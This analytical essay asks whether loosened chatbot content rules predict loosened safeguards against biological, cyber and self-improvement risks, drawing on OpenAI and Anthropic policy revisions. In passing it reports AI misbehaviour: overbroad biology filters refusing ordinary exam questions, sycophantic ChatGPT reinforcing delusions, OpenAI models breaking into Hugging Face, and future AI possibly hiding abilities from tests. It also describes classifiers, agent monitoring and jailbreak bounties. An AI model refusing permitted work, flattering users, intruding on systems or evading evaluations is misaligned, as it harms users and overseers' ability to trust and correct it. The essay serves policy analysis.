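# Whether loosened chatbot content rules predict loosened safeguards against catastrophic capabilities

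## The claim, its terms and what would count as evidence

AI developers restrict what their chatbots will do. Some of these restrictions are content rules, which govern what a chatbot may say or how it may sound, for example on adult fiction, politics, insults or tone. Others are catastrophic-risk safeguards, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling mass harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that acts or improves itself beyond human control. Since early 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has relaxed some of its content rules. Some critics take this as a sign that developers will relax catastrophic-risk safeguards too. Others answer that developers set the two kinds of restriction for different reasons.

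ChatGPT's ban on erotica was a content rule. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from around December (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*), but the company then postponed the launch twice (The Next Web, *When the machine asks you to stay*, 2026). An example of a catastrophic-risk safeguard is the biology check used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When a user asks Claude Fable 5 for help with virology or toxicology, an automated check intercepts the request and hands it to a weaker model. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find anywhere else (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

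### How developers enforce the two kinds of rule

The simplest tool is refusal, where the model itself declines a request because it was trained to. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in the Model Spec, which covers both kinds of rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the February announcement of a major revision, encouraged models to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions and, in the same sentence, barred them from ever giving detailed instructions for building a bomb. Most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and outside developers can override within limits set by a smaller group of platform-level rules. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its opening aims both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, so OpenAI has two rather different motives for its rules.

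A model can also over-refuse, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. This happens easily in biology because so much of the field is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

For the most dangerous subjects, developers add a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and flags those in a safeguarded area. Often a less capable model then answers the flagged request, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the areas where this happens: offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Attempts to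 extract the model's reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some that are probably harmless, and these make up the safety margin. At launch, the margin was so wide that the company blocked almost all biology queries. Developers can also offer trusted access, which gives verified users a version of a model with fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does this for professionals in that field. Other safeguards don't involve users' conversations, such as securing the files that make up a model and monitoring AI agents that work inside the company.

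A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the most relevant here, the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new in the sense that AI adds to it, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Hardly any content rules guard against risks that meet all these criteria.

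The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must cover development as well as release. In cybersecurity, Critical includes the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that reaching High in biology triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while reaching High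 in self-improvement triggers only security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

### Adler's argument

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in 2024, connected small risks to large ones in a *New York Times* essay of October 2025, which DT Next reprinted in condensed form as *Moral hazard*. In 2021 his team found that a customer's role-playing game kept turning into sexual fantasy, some of it involving children, and one analysis classed more than 30 percent of conversations as "explicitly lewd". OpenAI then prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler does not think erotica is bad in itself. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* quotes the original essay, in which Adler worried about users' "intense emotional attachment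 to AI chatbots" and wrote that a company claiming to have solved the resulting mental-health problems "should show its work". Adler then wrote of the whole industry that if developers want the public to trust them with far more powerful systems, "they must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today".

Read closely, this claim is about the burden of proof. A developer that has not shown it can manage today's simpler risks has not earned trust on the larger ones. This does not mean that the developer will fail on the larger ones, much less that allowing erotica makes it more likely to weaken a filter on virology. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, came closer to a forecast in *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, which called the episode "another warning sign about where the AI race is headed". Stated so that it can be tested, the forecast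 is that a developer that relaxes its content rules is more likely to relax its catastrophic-risk safeguards than it would otherwise have been.

Adler's essay contains two separate reasons for believing something of the kind, and they call for different evidence.

One concerns willingness. If commercial pressure can lead a company to loosen its rules on erotica, the argument goes, it can also lead the company to loosen its safeguards on biology. Adler writes that the industry cuts corners under pressure to compete, and in a podcast a month earlier (Frazier and Adler 2025, *Scaling Laws*), he argued that no AI company's safety practices are what it would choose without competitors. The essay's examples are that Elon Musk's company xAI delayed its safety framework, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to break promises to release safety-test data before major launches, and Anthropic softened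 its safety commitments. These examples don't involve content rules. They are direct evidence of how developers treat their larger commitments, so anyone who finds them convincing doesn't need to infer anything from rules on erotica.

The other reason is competence. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes the company's admission that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". Researchers had known of the problem for years, and Adler estimates that checking for it costs less than $10 in computing. He adds that mental-health harms are visible and measurable, whereas a future system that deceives people may hide its abilities from the tests. OpenAI's failure to catch the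 easier problem therefore gives little assurance that it would catch deception of this kind.

This second argument is the more interesting of the two, but it is limited because OpenAI failed to check for sycophancy rather than deciding to relax a rule on it. The episode may predict other failures to check, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a company deliberately permits more. Biology and cybersecurity also have assigned tests, thresholds and a review group, and sycophancy had none of these, so the failure is most informative about dangers that safety frameworks do not yet cover, which are not always minor.

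### Altman's line at harm to others

Altman had already given the opposing answer in a post on 15 October 2025, the day after the announcement. He wrote that adult freedom had limits: "we will still not allow things that cause harm to others". Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut* quotes most of the post, including a comparison with R-rated films and the remark that OpenAI is not "the elected moral police of the world". On this view, erotica and bioweapons differ in kind because an adult who reads erotica accepts the risk to himself, while a bioweapon harms people who never agreed to the risk.

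The statement is limited as evidence because it is a chief executive's promise made during a public row and, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* points out, it left harm to others undefined. In an August interview, Altman had said he was proud of OpenAI for resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", though he conceded that "sometimes we do get tempted". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, contrasts the first remark with the October reversal. However, OpenAI had already drawn the distinction eight months earlier, in the February Model Spec, which opened up controversial topics while keeping restrictions on bombs and terrorism.

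Adler accepts much of the distinction too. In the podcast he dismissed "tone policing" as a watered-down version of the safety problem, mostly about companies protecting their brands. If that is right, a developer could drop many rules about tone without weakening anything that protects the public from mass harm. The two men disagree about mental health. Altman separates harm to oneself from harm to others, and that distinction alone would put the suicides Adler describes on the permissive side. But Altman also said that OpenAI would treat users in crisis very differently and was "not loosening any policies related to mental health". A day earlier he had said that the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", referring to restrictions it had imposed because of mental health. Both statements can be true if the rules for people in crisis stay the same while everyone else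 gets more latitude, but they show how easily the meaning of "loosen" can shift.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The common-cause hypothesis is that one disposition or pressure drives both kinds of loosening, so that loosened content rules predict loosened safeguards against catastrophic capabilities. At OpenAI, two obvious candidates for that cause could be leadership and competition. The company's leadership makes the final decision on catastrophic-risk safeguards, and its chief executive announced the change on erotica. OpenAI's written policy also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise.

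The separate-treatment hypothesis is that developers decide content rules and safeguards against catastrophic capabilities on different grounds, so the content rules are weak evidence about the safeguards. Content rules would depend on complaints, taste, law and reputation, while safeguards would depend on measured capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recommended something like this when OpenAI published its first Model Spec. In *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, he proposed splitting a single rule on dangerous information into one about catastrophic harm and another about self-harm, because the rule about catastrophic harm needs to be obeyed more exactly and be far harder to get around.

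Under the trade-off hypothesis, relaxing minor rules makes strict major ones easier to keep. Users who meet fewer pointless refusals have less reason to resent the ones that remain, and staff who spend less time debating profanity rules have more time to work on safeguards in areas such as virology. If this is so, loosened content rules weakly predict tighter safeguards.

| Hypothesis | Timing | Differences between developers | Documents that change both kinds of rule at once |
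|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Safeguards weaken along with content rules or soon after, especially when a rival gains ground | Developers with the freest chatbots have the weakest safeguards | Both kinds of rule move in the permissive direction |
| Separate treatment | Content rules follow complaints and product launches; safeguards follow test results and better filters | No steady relation between the two | One kind of rule moves and the other stays, or each moves for its own stated reason |
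| Trade-off | Safeguards hold or tighten as content rules relax | Developers with freer chatbots have somewhat stricter safeguards | Minor rules go, and major ones stay or become firmer |

Some of these tests are better than others. AI developers change their products so often that almost any two changes fall close together, so a safeguard loosened a few weeks after a content rule proves little by itself. The sequence would be stronger evidence if no better filter or new test result justified weakening the safeguard, and if this happened more than once. Comparisons between developers are limited because there are only about a dozen companies. They are also useful for testing only one version of the common-cause hypothesis, in which the cause is a disposition, such as a careless culture at one company. In that case, developers that loosen their content rules more should also loosen their safeguards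 more. Competition, the other possible cause, affects all developers, so they may look much alike even if the hypothesis is true.

Documents that revise both kinds of rule are the clearest evidence, because the same company makes both decisions on the same day and under the same pressures. OpenAI produced one on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. OpenAI had largely cut what it called style guidance, including whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. That counts against the common-cause hypothesis. One edit supports that hypothesis: OpenAI moved the rule that a model should control and report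 the side effects of its actions from the highest level of authority to a level that users can override, though an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted judged that little would change in practice. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, as the trade-off hypothesis would predict. A single revision cannot decide between separate treatment and trade-off. Unchanged wording is also weaker evidence than unchanged practice, because a company gives up nothing by leaving a red line in a document until a product conflicts with it.

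Sometimes an edit means different things under the common-cause and trade-off hypotheses. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to the Model Spec and its rules on political campaigning. On the common-cause view, the company dropped a safeguard. OpenAI described the whole revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which is nearly a statement of the trade-off hypothesis. To tell which description is right, one would have to see whether protection in the remaining categories improved.

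### Two meanings of "loosened"

Absolute strictness refers to whether a safeguard lets through more or less than it did last year. Protection relative to capability refers to how well the safeguard matches what the current model can do. The two can move in opposite directions because models' capabilities change.

OpenAI's models improved quickly on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of staged hacking problems. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that those scores were the share of harmful requests that produce a working attack once they reach the model. If a classifier stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests, the 10 that reach the August model produce 2.7 working attacks on average. If the developer then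 improves the classifier so that it stops 95, the 5 that reach the November model produce 3.8, about 40 percent more attacks from half as many requests. The classifier would have to stop at least 97 to keep the number of attacks from rising.

OpenAI's monitoring changed in a similar way in the summer of 2026. The company had been monitoring its own agents for dangerous behaviour mainly in the uses it considered riskiest, and not in every training run where a model could use tools. Then OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by monitoring much more widely, isolating test environments more strongly, and pausing one kind of training for two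 weeks for the latest models intended for release. These safeguards were stricter than the company's earlier ones, but they were still catching up with its models, and OpenAI's own standard was that safeguards "must stay ahead of those risks".

Even a measure of absolute strictness can mislead, depending on what it counts. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the company was "loosening" its guardrails, while Anthropic described the change as reducing false positives. A count of blocked requests doesn't show whether a filter has become weaker or more accurate. That depends on how many dangerous requests now get through.

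The two meanings roughly match the two halves of Adler's argument. If a company lacks the will to keep a burdensome safeguard, it will relax it, and its absolute strictness will fall. A company that lacks the competence to keep up may fall behind even while tightening its safeguards every quarter, and somebody who watched only for relaxed rules would miss the problem.

### Why the answer matters

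One argument for expecting disaster from AI is that developers will deploy dangerous systems despite knowing the risks, because each fears that a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead. Adler calls this "regretful racing". In his account, companies look for safety measures that are effective enough but won't lose them their lead, since a company that gives up its lead also gives up its influence over how things go. The argument depends on the premise that developers under pressure abandon protections they would prefer to keep.

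Evidence for that premise is scarce. Companies rarely have to decide whether to release a model near a Critical threshold, and outsiders see little of how they make that decision. Chatbot rules change often and publicly, so they offer an early warning if the common-cause hypothesis is right. If it is wrong, people who rely on that warning will raise false alarms when a company allows erotica and, more seriously, will be reassured by strict content rules even when the developer has done little about biological weapons.

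However, the larger argument does not depend on the chatbot record. A developer could keep every safeguard as strict as it was last year and still release something dangerous because the model had become more capable.

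## Listing what was relaxed in tone, refusals and adult content

A test of whether relaxed content rules predict weaker safeguards must start with a list of the rules that developers relaxed. Headlines are an unreliable source for this list because companies sometimes announce changes they never make, and several headlines may describe the same change.

Each entry should give the date, the rule that changed and the developer's reason. The separate-treatment hypothesis predicts that developers will give different reasons for changing content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards. The entry should also record whether the change reached users, since developers can announce changes without making them, and whether the developer later reversed it, since a developer that retreats under criticism is not simply moving towards fewer rules. The last column is the most important and should record any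 changes the same document made to catastrophic-risk safeguards.

The six cases below are a selection, so their number says nothing about how often developers relax their rules.

| Date | Content rule | Developer's reason | Reached users? | Reversed? | Catastrophic-risk rule in the same document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI opens up sensitive topics in the Model Spec | Intellectual freedom | In part | No | Weapons ban kept |
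| July 2025 onwards | xAI adds sexualised features to its chatbot, Grok | Launched as product features | Yes | In part, January 2026 | No document to compare |
| August 2025, when made public | Meta's internal guidelines allow romantic chat with children | Meta called the passages mistaken | Guidelines were in use | Yes | No known change |
| August 2025 | Anthropic eases its ban on political content | Users said it blocked legitimate work | Yes, from September | No | Cyber section added, weapons ban made more specific |
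| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI plans erotica for verified adults | Freedom for adult users | No | Shelved, March 2026 | Weapons ban placed beyond override |
| October 2026 | OpenAI retires most style rules in the Model Spec | Capable models need judgement | In part | No | Red lines kept, oversight section added, one rule on side effects lowered |

### What OpenAI kept and dropped in the Model Spec

OpenAI has published dated editions of the Model Spec since May 2024, so readers can trace changes to individual rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed a ban on information hazards, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm, among the original rules. The first edition also banned anything unsuitable for a professional setting, which covered erotica, gore and unprompted swearing. By February 2025 OpenAI had narrowed this rule to erotica and extreme gore, and it allowed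 even these in scientific, historical, news or creative contexts. The rule against swearing moved to the lowest level of authority, where a user can lift it implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

OpenAI did not relax its ban on weapons help along with these rules. In the February edition, OpenAI (2025) barred the model from giving any steps for "creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no exception for historical or informational questions. OpenAI (2025) kept this wording in the 27 October edition.

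OpenAI did change how firmly the weapons rule binds the company itself. In February, the weapons and erotica rules were both at the top level of authority, then called Platform, along with the system messages that OpenAI inserts into conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company split this level in two on 12 September 2025. No message can override rules at the new Root level, but OpenAI can vary rules at the System level below it, for example according to the user's age. The October edition puts the weapons rule at Root and the erotica rule at System, so on paper OpenAI can no longer switch off the weapons rule with a message but can still switch off the erotica rule for adults.

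That single reorganisation loosened a content rule and made a weapons rule firmer, as we would expect if OpenAI treats the two separately. The evidence is weaker because Root also includes rules on copyright, privacy and hateful content, so the ban on reproducing song lyrics has the same formal authority as the ban on explaining how to grow a pathogen. OpenAI can also rewrite the whole document at any time.

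The weapons rule has an exception too. OpenAI describes only sexual content involving minors as "prohibited", which means that the model must never produce it in any form. Weapons instructions are "restricted", and the model may translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that a user has supplied. Under the October edition, it must not add dangerous details, fill in missing parts or correct the instructions. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from a new version of it. This is convincing for spell-checking but less so for translation, since a person who cannot read a laboratory protocol does gain from having it in their own language. OpenAI adds that it may block particular requests by other means. The exception already existed in February, so it is not evidence of loosening during 2025.

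Meanwhile, OpenAI softened how its models refuse. In September 2025 it adopted what it calls safe completion, in which the model declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with whatever it safely can. The February and October 2025 editions both include a user who asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb. In February the approved answer was a one-line apology. In October the model still declined to give instructions for explosives, but it offered to explain how engineers approach remote activation in fields such as robotics. Both editions also include a user who wants to produce more of a dangerous agent from a tiny sample. The approved answer to that request remained a flat refusal, and OpenAI added a note that a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent.

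A critic could fairly object to the new bomb answer, because remote activation is part of what the user asked for. However, a conventional bomb is well short of mass harm, and OpenAI left the refusal in its biological threat example as blunt as before. The general change in tone therefore did not extend to the most dangerous subject, at least in the examples the model is supposed to learn from.

The October 2026 reorganisation removed far more guidance on style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may now take a side if a user asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged, including the commitment that OpenAI's models should never help create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. But he also noticed that OpenAI's description of what Root rules are for now puts less weight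 on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on privacy and obeying the law. He thinks this is a bad change, though he notes that most of the key elements are still there.

Other edits made that day tightened the document. The model must now treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. It also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work. Both additions concern the actions of AI agents, and OpenAI made them in the same revision that removed its guidance on being curious. The edit to the purpose of Root rules can fit the common-cause hypothesis, but these additions are harder to reconcile with it.

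### Announcements that never became changes

ChatGPT's adult mode is probably the best-known item on the list, but counting its announcement as a relaxed rule means counting a change that users never received. Thirteen days after Altman announced it, OpenAI published an edition of the Model Spec that still told the model not to generate erotica. In one of its examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer is a story without explicit detail. OpenAI postponed adult mode twice, then shelved it in March 2026.

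The episode is still evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were willing to do. A supporter of the common-cause hypothesis could say that they wanted to relax the rule but circumstances stopped them. That may be right, but then the fair comparison is with what those leaders have wanted to do about biology or cybersecurity, not with a safeguard that OpenAI actually weakened.

OpenAI also made some content rules stricter in the same months. The October 2025 edition added a Root-level section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. It also extended the self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania. In December the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which have the model refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them. These changes address the emotional attachment that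 worried Adler. Listing only the relaxations would give a misleading picture of how OpenAI's content rules changed.

OpenAI stated in both 2025 editions of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text, and Constantin reports the same admission about the 2026 edition. In February 2025 OpenAI did offer some evidence that the rules were reaching its models. It tested them on difficult prompts written for each principle and found that they followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from May 2024. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to better training and only some of it to the new rules. The table therefore marks both Model Spec revisions as having reached users in part. The models may also not fully reflect the unchanged weapons ban.

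### Counting one policy shift several times

OpenAI's plan for adult content developed in stages, so a careless list could easily count it three times. Both 2025 editions of the Model Spec include a note saying that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first edition came out, and that OpenAI was exploring how to provide one. The list might enter that note under February, the erotica rule's move to the System level under September, and Altman's announcement under October.

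Listing the same relaxation more than once can substantially inflate the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the common-cause hypothesis even odds, and that each independent relaxation multiplies those odds by 1.5. One relaxation raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent. Three multiply the odds by about 3.4 and raise the probability to 77 percent. If all three entries describe the same plan, the extra 17 points come from counting that plan three times.

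OpenAI republishes the whole Model Spec whenever it revises it, so it is easy to make the same mistake here. The company announced revisions in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026, and many of the changes were clarifications or added protections for teenagers. The August revision, for example, set out what kinds of relationship with a chatbot are appropriate for teens and removed guidance written for older models. A rule belongs on the list when its wording or level of authority changes, and it should be listed once for that change, even if the new wording remains in four later editions.

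If two competing developers relax the same rule because customers made the same complaint, their decisions are not fully independent evidence that they are inclined to be permissive. Political content may be an example. OpenAI allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbids messages tailored to particular people or groups. Anthropic moved to a similar position in August 2025. Both companies may simply have found that a blanket ban annoyed people writing about politics for ordinary reasons.

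### Grok and Meta

In July 2025 xAI gave Grok an animated companion that flirted with users, and in August it added an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Around the end of the year people used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Regulators in several countries objected. In January 2026 xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying users, then blocked edits there that put real people in revealing clothing.

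The altered photographs are more informative than the companion because they injure real people, and Altman drew the line at harm to others. In its note about a grown-up mode, OpenAI promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A company that releases a tool capable of such harm, and restricts it only after a public outcry, has given some evidence of carelessness towards third parties, which could plausibly extend to more dangerous capabilities. But xAI changed a product and did not revise its biological or cyber safeguards in any accompanying document, so those safeguards have to be examined directly.

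Meta's chatbot guidelines were permissive, but they may not have been relaxed. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken, and removed them. Reuters did not establish that an earlier rule had been stricter, and the only change with a clear date is the removal, which tightened the rules.

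For that reason Meta's guidelines are poor evidence of a trend towards looser rules and better evidence about the company's competence. Staff from its legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the written standards, yet nobody stopped a rule that Meta could not defend once outsiders saw it. This is worse in one respect than OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy, because Meta's reviewers had the offending words in front of them.

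### Anthropic's revision of August 2025

Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. Users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes" or that target voters and campaigns. The change was part of a revision announced on 15 August 2025, to take effect a month later (Anthropic, *Usage policy update*, 2025).

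In the same revision Anthropic added a section prohibiting "malicious computer, network, and infrastructure compromise activities". It did so because it saw new risks of malware and large-scale abuse, not because of complaints. AI agents had improved rapidly over the previous year, and Anthropic had released some of its own. Security researchers could still use Claude to look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

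The announcement leaves out a change to the weapons rules. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an article from The Verge, compared the old and new policies and found that Anthropic now specifically banned the development of high-yield explosives and of biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. This change is smaller than it sounds because the old policy already prohibited producing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems designed to harm people, which covered biological weapons. The cyber section tightened the policy more.

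The case favours the separate-treatment hypothesis. In a single document, Anthropic relaxed its political rules because of user complaints and tightened its cyber rules because of new capabilities, and the hypothesis predicts this difference in reasons. If competition had been pushing Anthropic to permit more of everything, the cyber rules would have been an obvious place to relax, since coding agents were among its main products. The trade-off hypothesis also predicts changes in opposite directions, but it has less support because Anthropic did not link the two decisions, for example by saying that fewer political refusals freed staff to work on cyberattacks.

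In the same revision, Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement without changing what they allow. It also specified that its extra requirements for legal, financial and employment uses, such as having a human check the output, apply only when consumers see the results, not when one business serves another. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it reduced the obligations of any business that had been following the stricter reading. If the revision changed these requirements at all, it loosened them. They protect people from bad decisions about their jobs or money, so they fall somewhere between content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards.

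Another, more cynical explanation of the two main changes is that a company that wants to relax one rule can easily add a stern paragraph about another, particularly if it forbids things that few customers would admit to wanting. This is less likely for weapons, because Anthropic had already introduced a stricter tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, in May, three months before it made the policy's wording more specific. For cyberattacks, the policy text alone cannot rule out the cynical explanation, and better evidence would be whether Anthropic's filters and access rules also became stricter.

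Easing a ban on campaign writing was also a modest step. It required little appetite for risk from Anthropic, and a tolerance for risk that would appear under heavier pressure might not appear here. OpenAI's reorganisation in autumn 2025 is a useful second case because it involved the rule on erotica, where the commercial temptation was greater. There too the weapons rule became firmer as the content rule became easier to relax, although OpenAI shelved adult mode before anyone could see the effects of a launch.

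## Judging changes to biological safeguards: a more accurate filter or a weaker one

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their written bans on weapons in 2025. Those bans meant more once the companies had to enforce them on products that people wanted to use. Both began enforcing them in biology that year, and a year later Anthropic's customers were complaining about the effects.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025

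In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic requires these for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could give this much help, but it could no longer rule this out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor in the relevant tests. It therefore adopted the protections as a precaution.

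The main addition was a set of real-time classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, that separates prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that may be acceptable but could also help someone build a weapon. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Anthropic also added slower monitoring, which cannot stop a conversation but can examine it more carefully afterwards and estimate how much the classifiers miss. It offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past both the model's training and the classifiers.

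At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not intend them to stop someone from extracting a single well-known fact, such as a chemical formula. Experts had told the company that AI would mostly help a weapons project through repeated assistance over a long period, so it focused on stopping attackers who could get past the safeguards repeatedly.

ASL-3 also covers theft, because anyone who steals a model can run it without the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company uses more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying a model's very large files would take long enough for someone to notice.

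OpenAI took a similar step two months later. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for the user, and for the first time treated a model as High in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines High as giving meaningful help to novices with some relevant training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its next models to reach this level.

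OpenAI, too, was acting on incomplete evidence. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In one test, people without a background in biology answered long written questions about two dangerous agents. On the first, they averaged 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the second, they did slightly worse with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI designed the test to detect a large effect, so the results don't rule out a modest one.

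OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with turning biology into weapons and to give only general answers on riskier dual-use topics. It also added two monitors that check all of the agent's traffic. The first is fast and flags text about biology. The second, a slower reasoning model, rates how dangerous the flagged text is and determines whether the user may see it. Biology experts help review suspicious accounts. From this release on, a faulty filter could do real damage. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the release, points out that OpenAI was for the first time calling a model safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

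Both companies tightened their biological safeguards before they had proof that they needed to. OpenAI did so five months after it opened up sensitive topics, and Anthropic did so three months before it eased its ban on political content. If one permissive impulse had driven all these decisions, the biological safeguards should have weakened at the same time. But both companies had already promised in their safety frameworks to add protections at about this point, so they were partly keeping their word. They were also responding to more capable models, and even the stricter safeguards may have provided less protection relative to what the models could do. A better test of the companies' willingness to maintain the safeguards would come when the safeguards began to annoy paying customers.

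### Claude Fable 5 and the August rewrite

That happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations, but it has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow biology filter of 2025 was enough. It had become worried about well-resourced attackers as well as novices, and its models had become much better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at a step in designing gene therapies, without specific training for the task.

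Fable 5 sent almost every biology request to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covers every subject, so it is weak evidence of what biologists experienced. An outside tester, seconds0, found that the filter blocked ordinary exam questions. One was a high-school biology question about how cells use the energy that electrons give up, and another was a college medicine question about how muscles recover after intense exercise.

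pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. According to The Next Web, some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 fared worse. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, they got an outright refusal and no answer, unless they turned on the fallback themselves.

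Anthropic chose a very broad filter, expecting complaints, because building a precise one first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The wish to release early therefore made this safeguard cruder and wider, so it also blocked harmless questions. Once the people asking those questions complained, the company had a commercial reason to block less.

In August Anthropic replaced the filter. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research while letting more ordinary requests through. The new version led to the 85 percent fall in biology-related fallbacks, which Anthropic measured in its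 own tests across its products.

Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms and teach biology with far fewer interruptions, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work.

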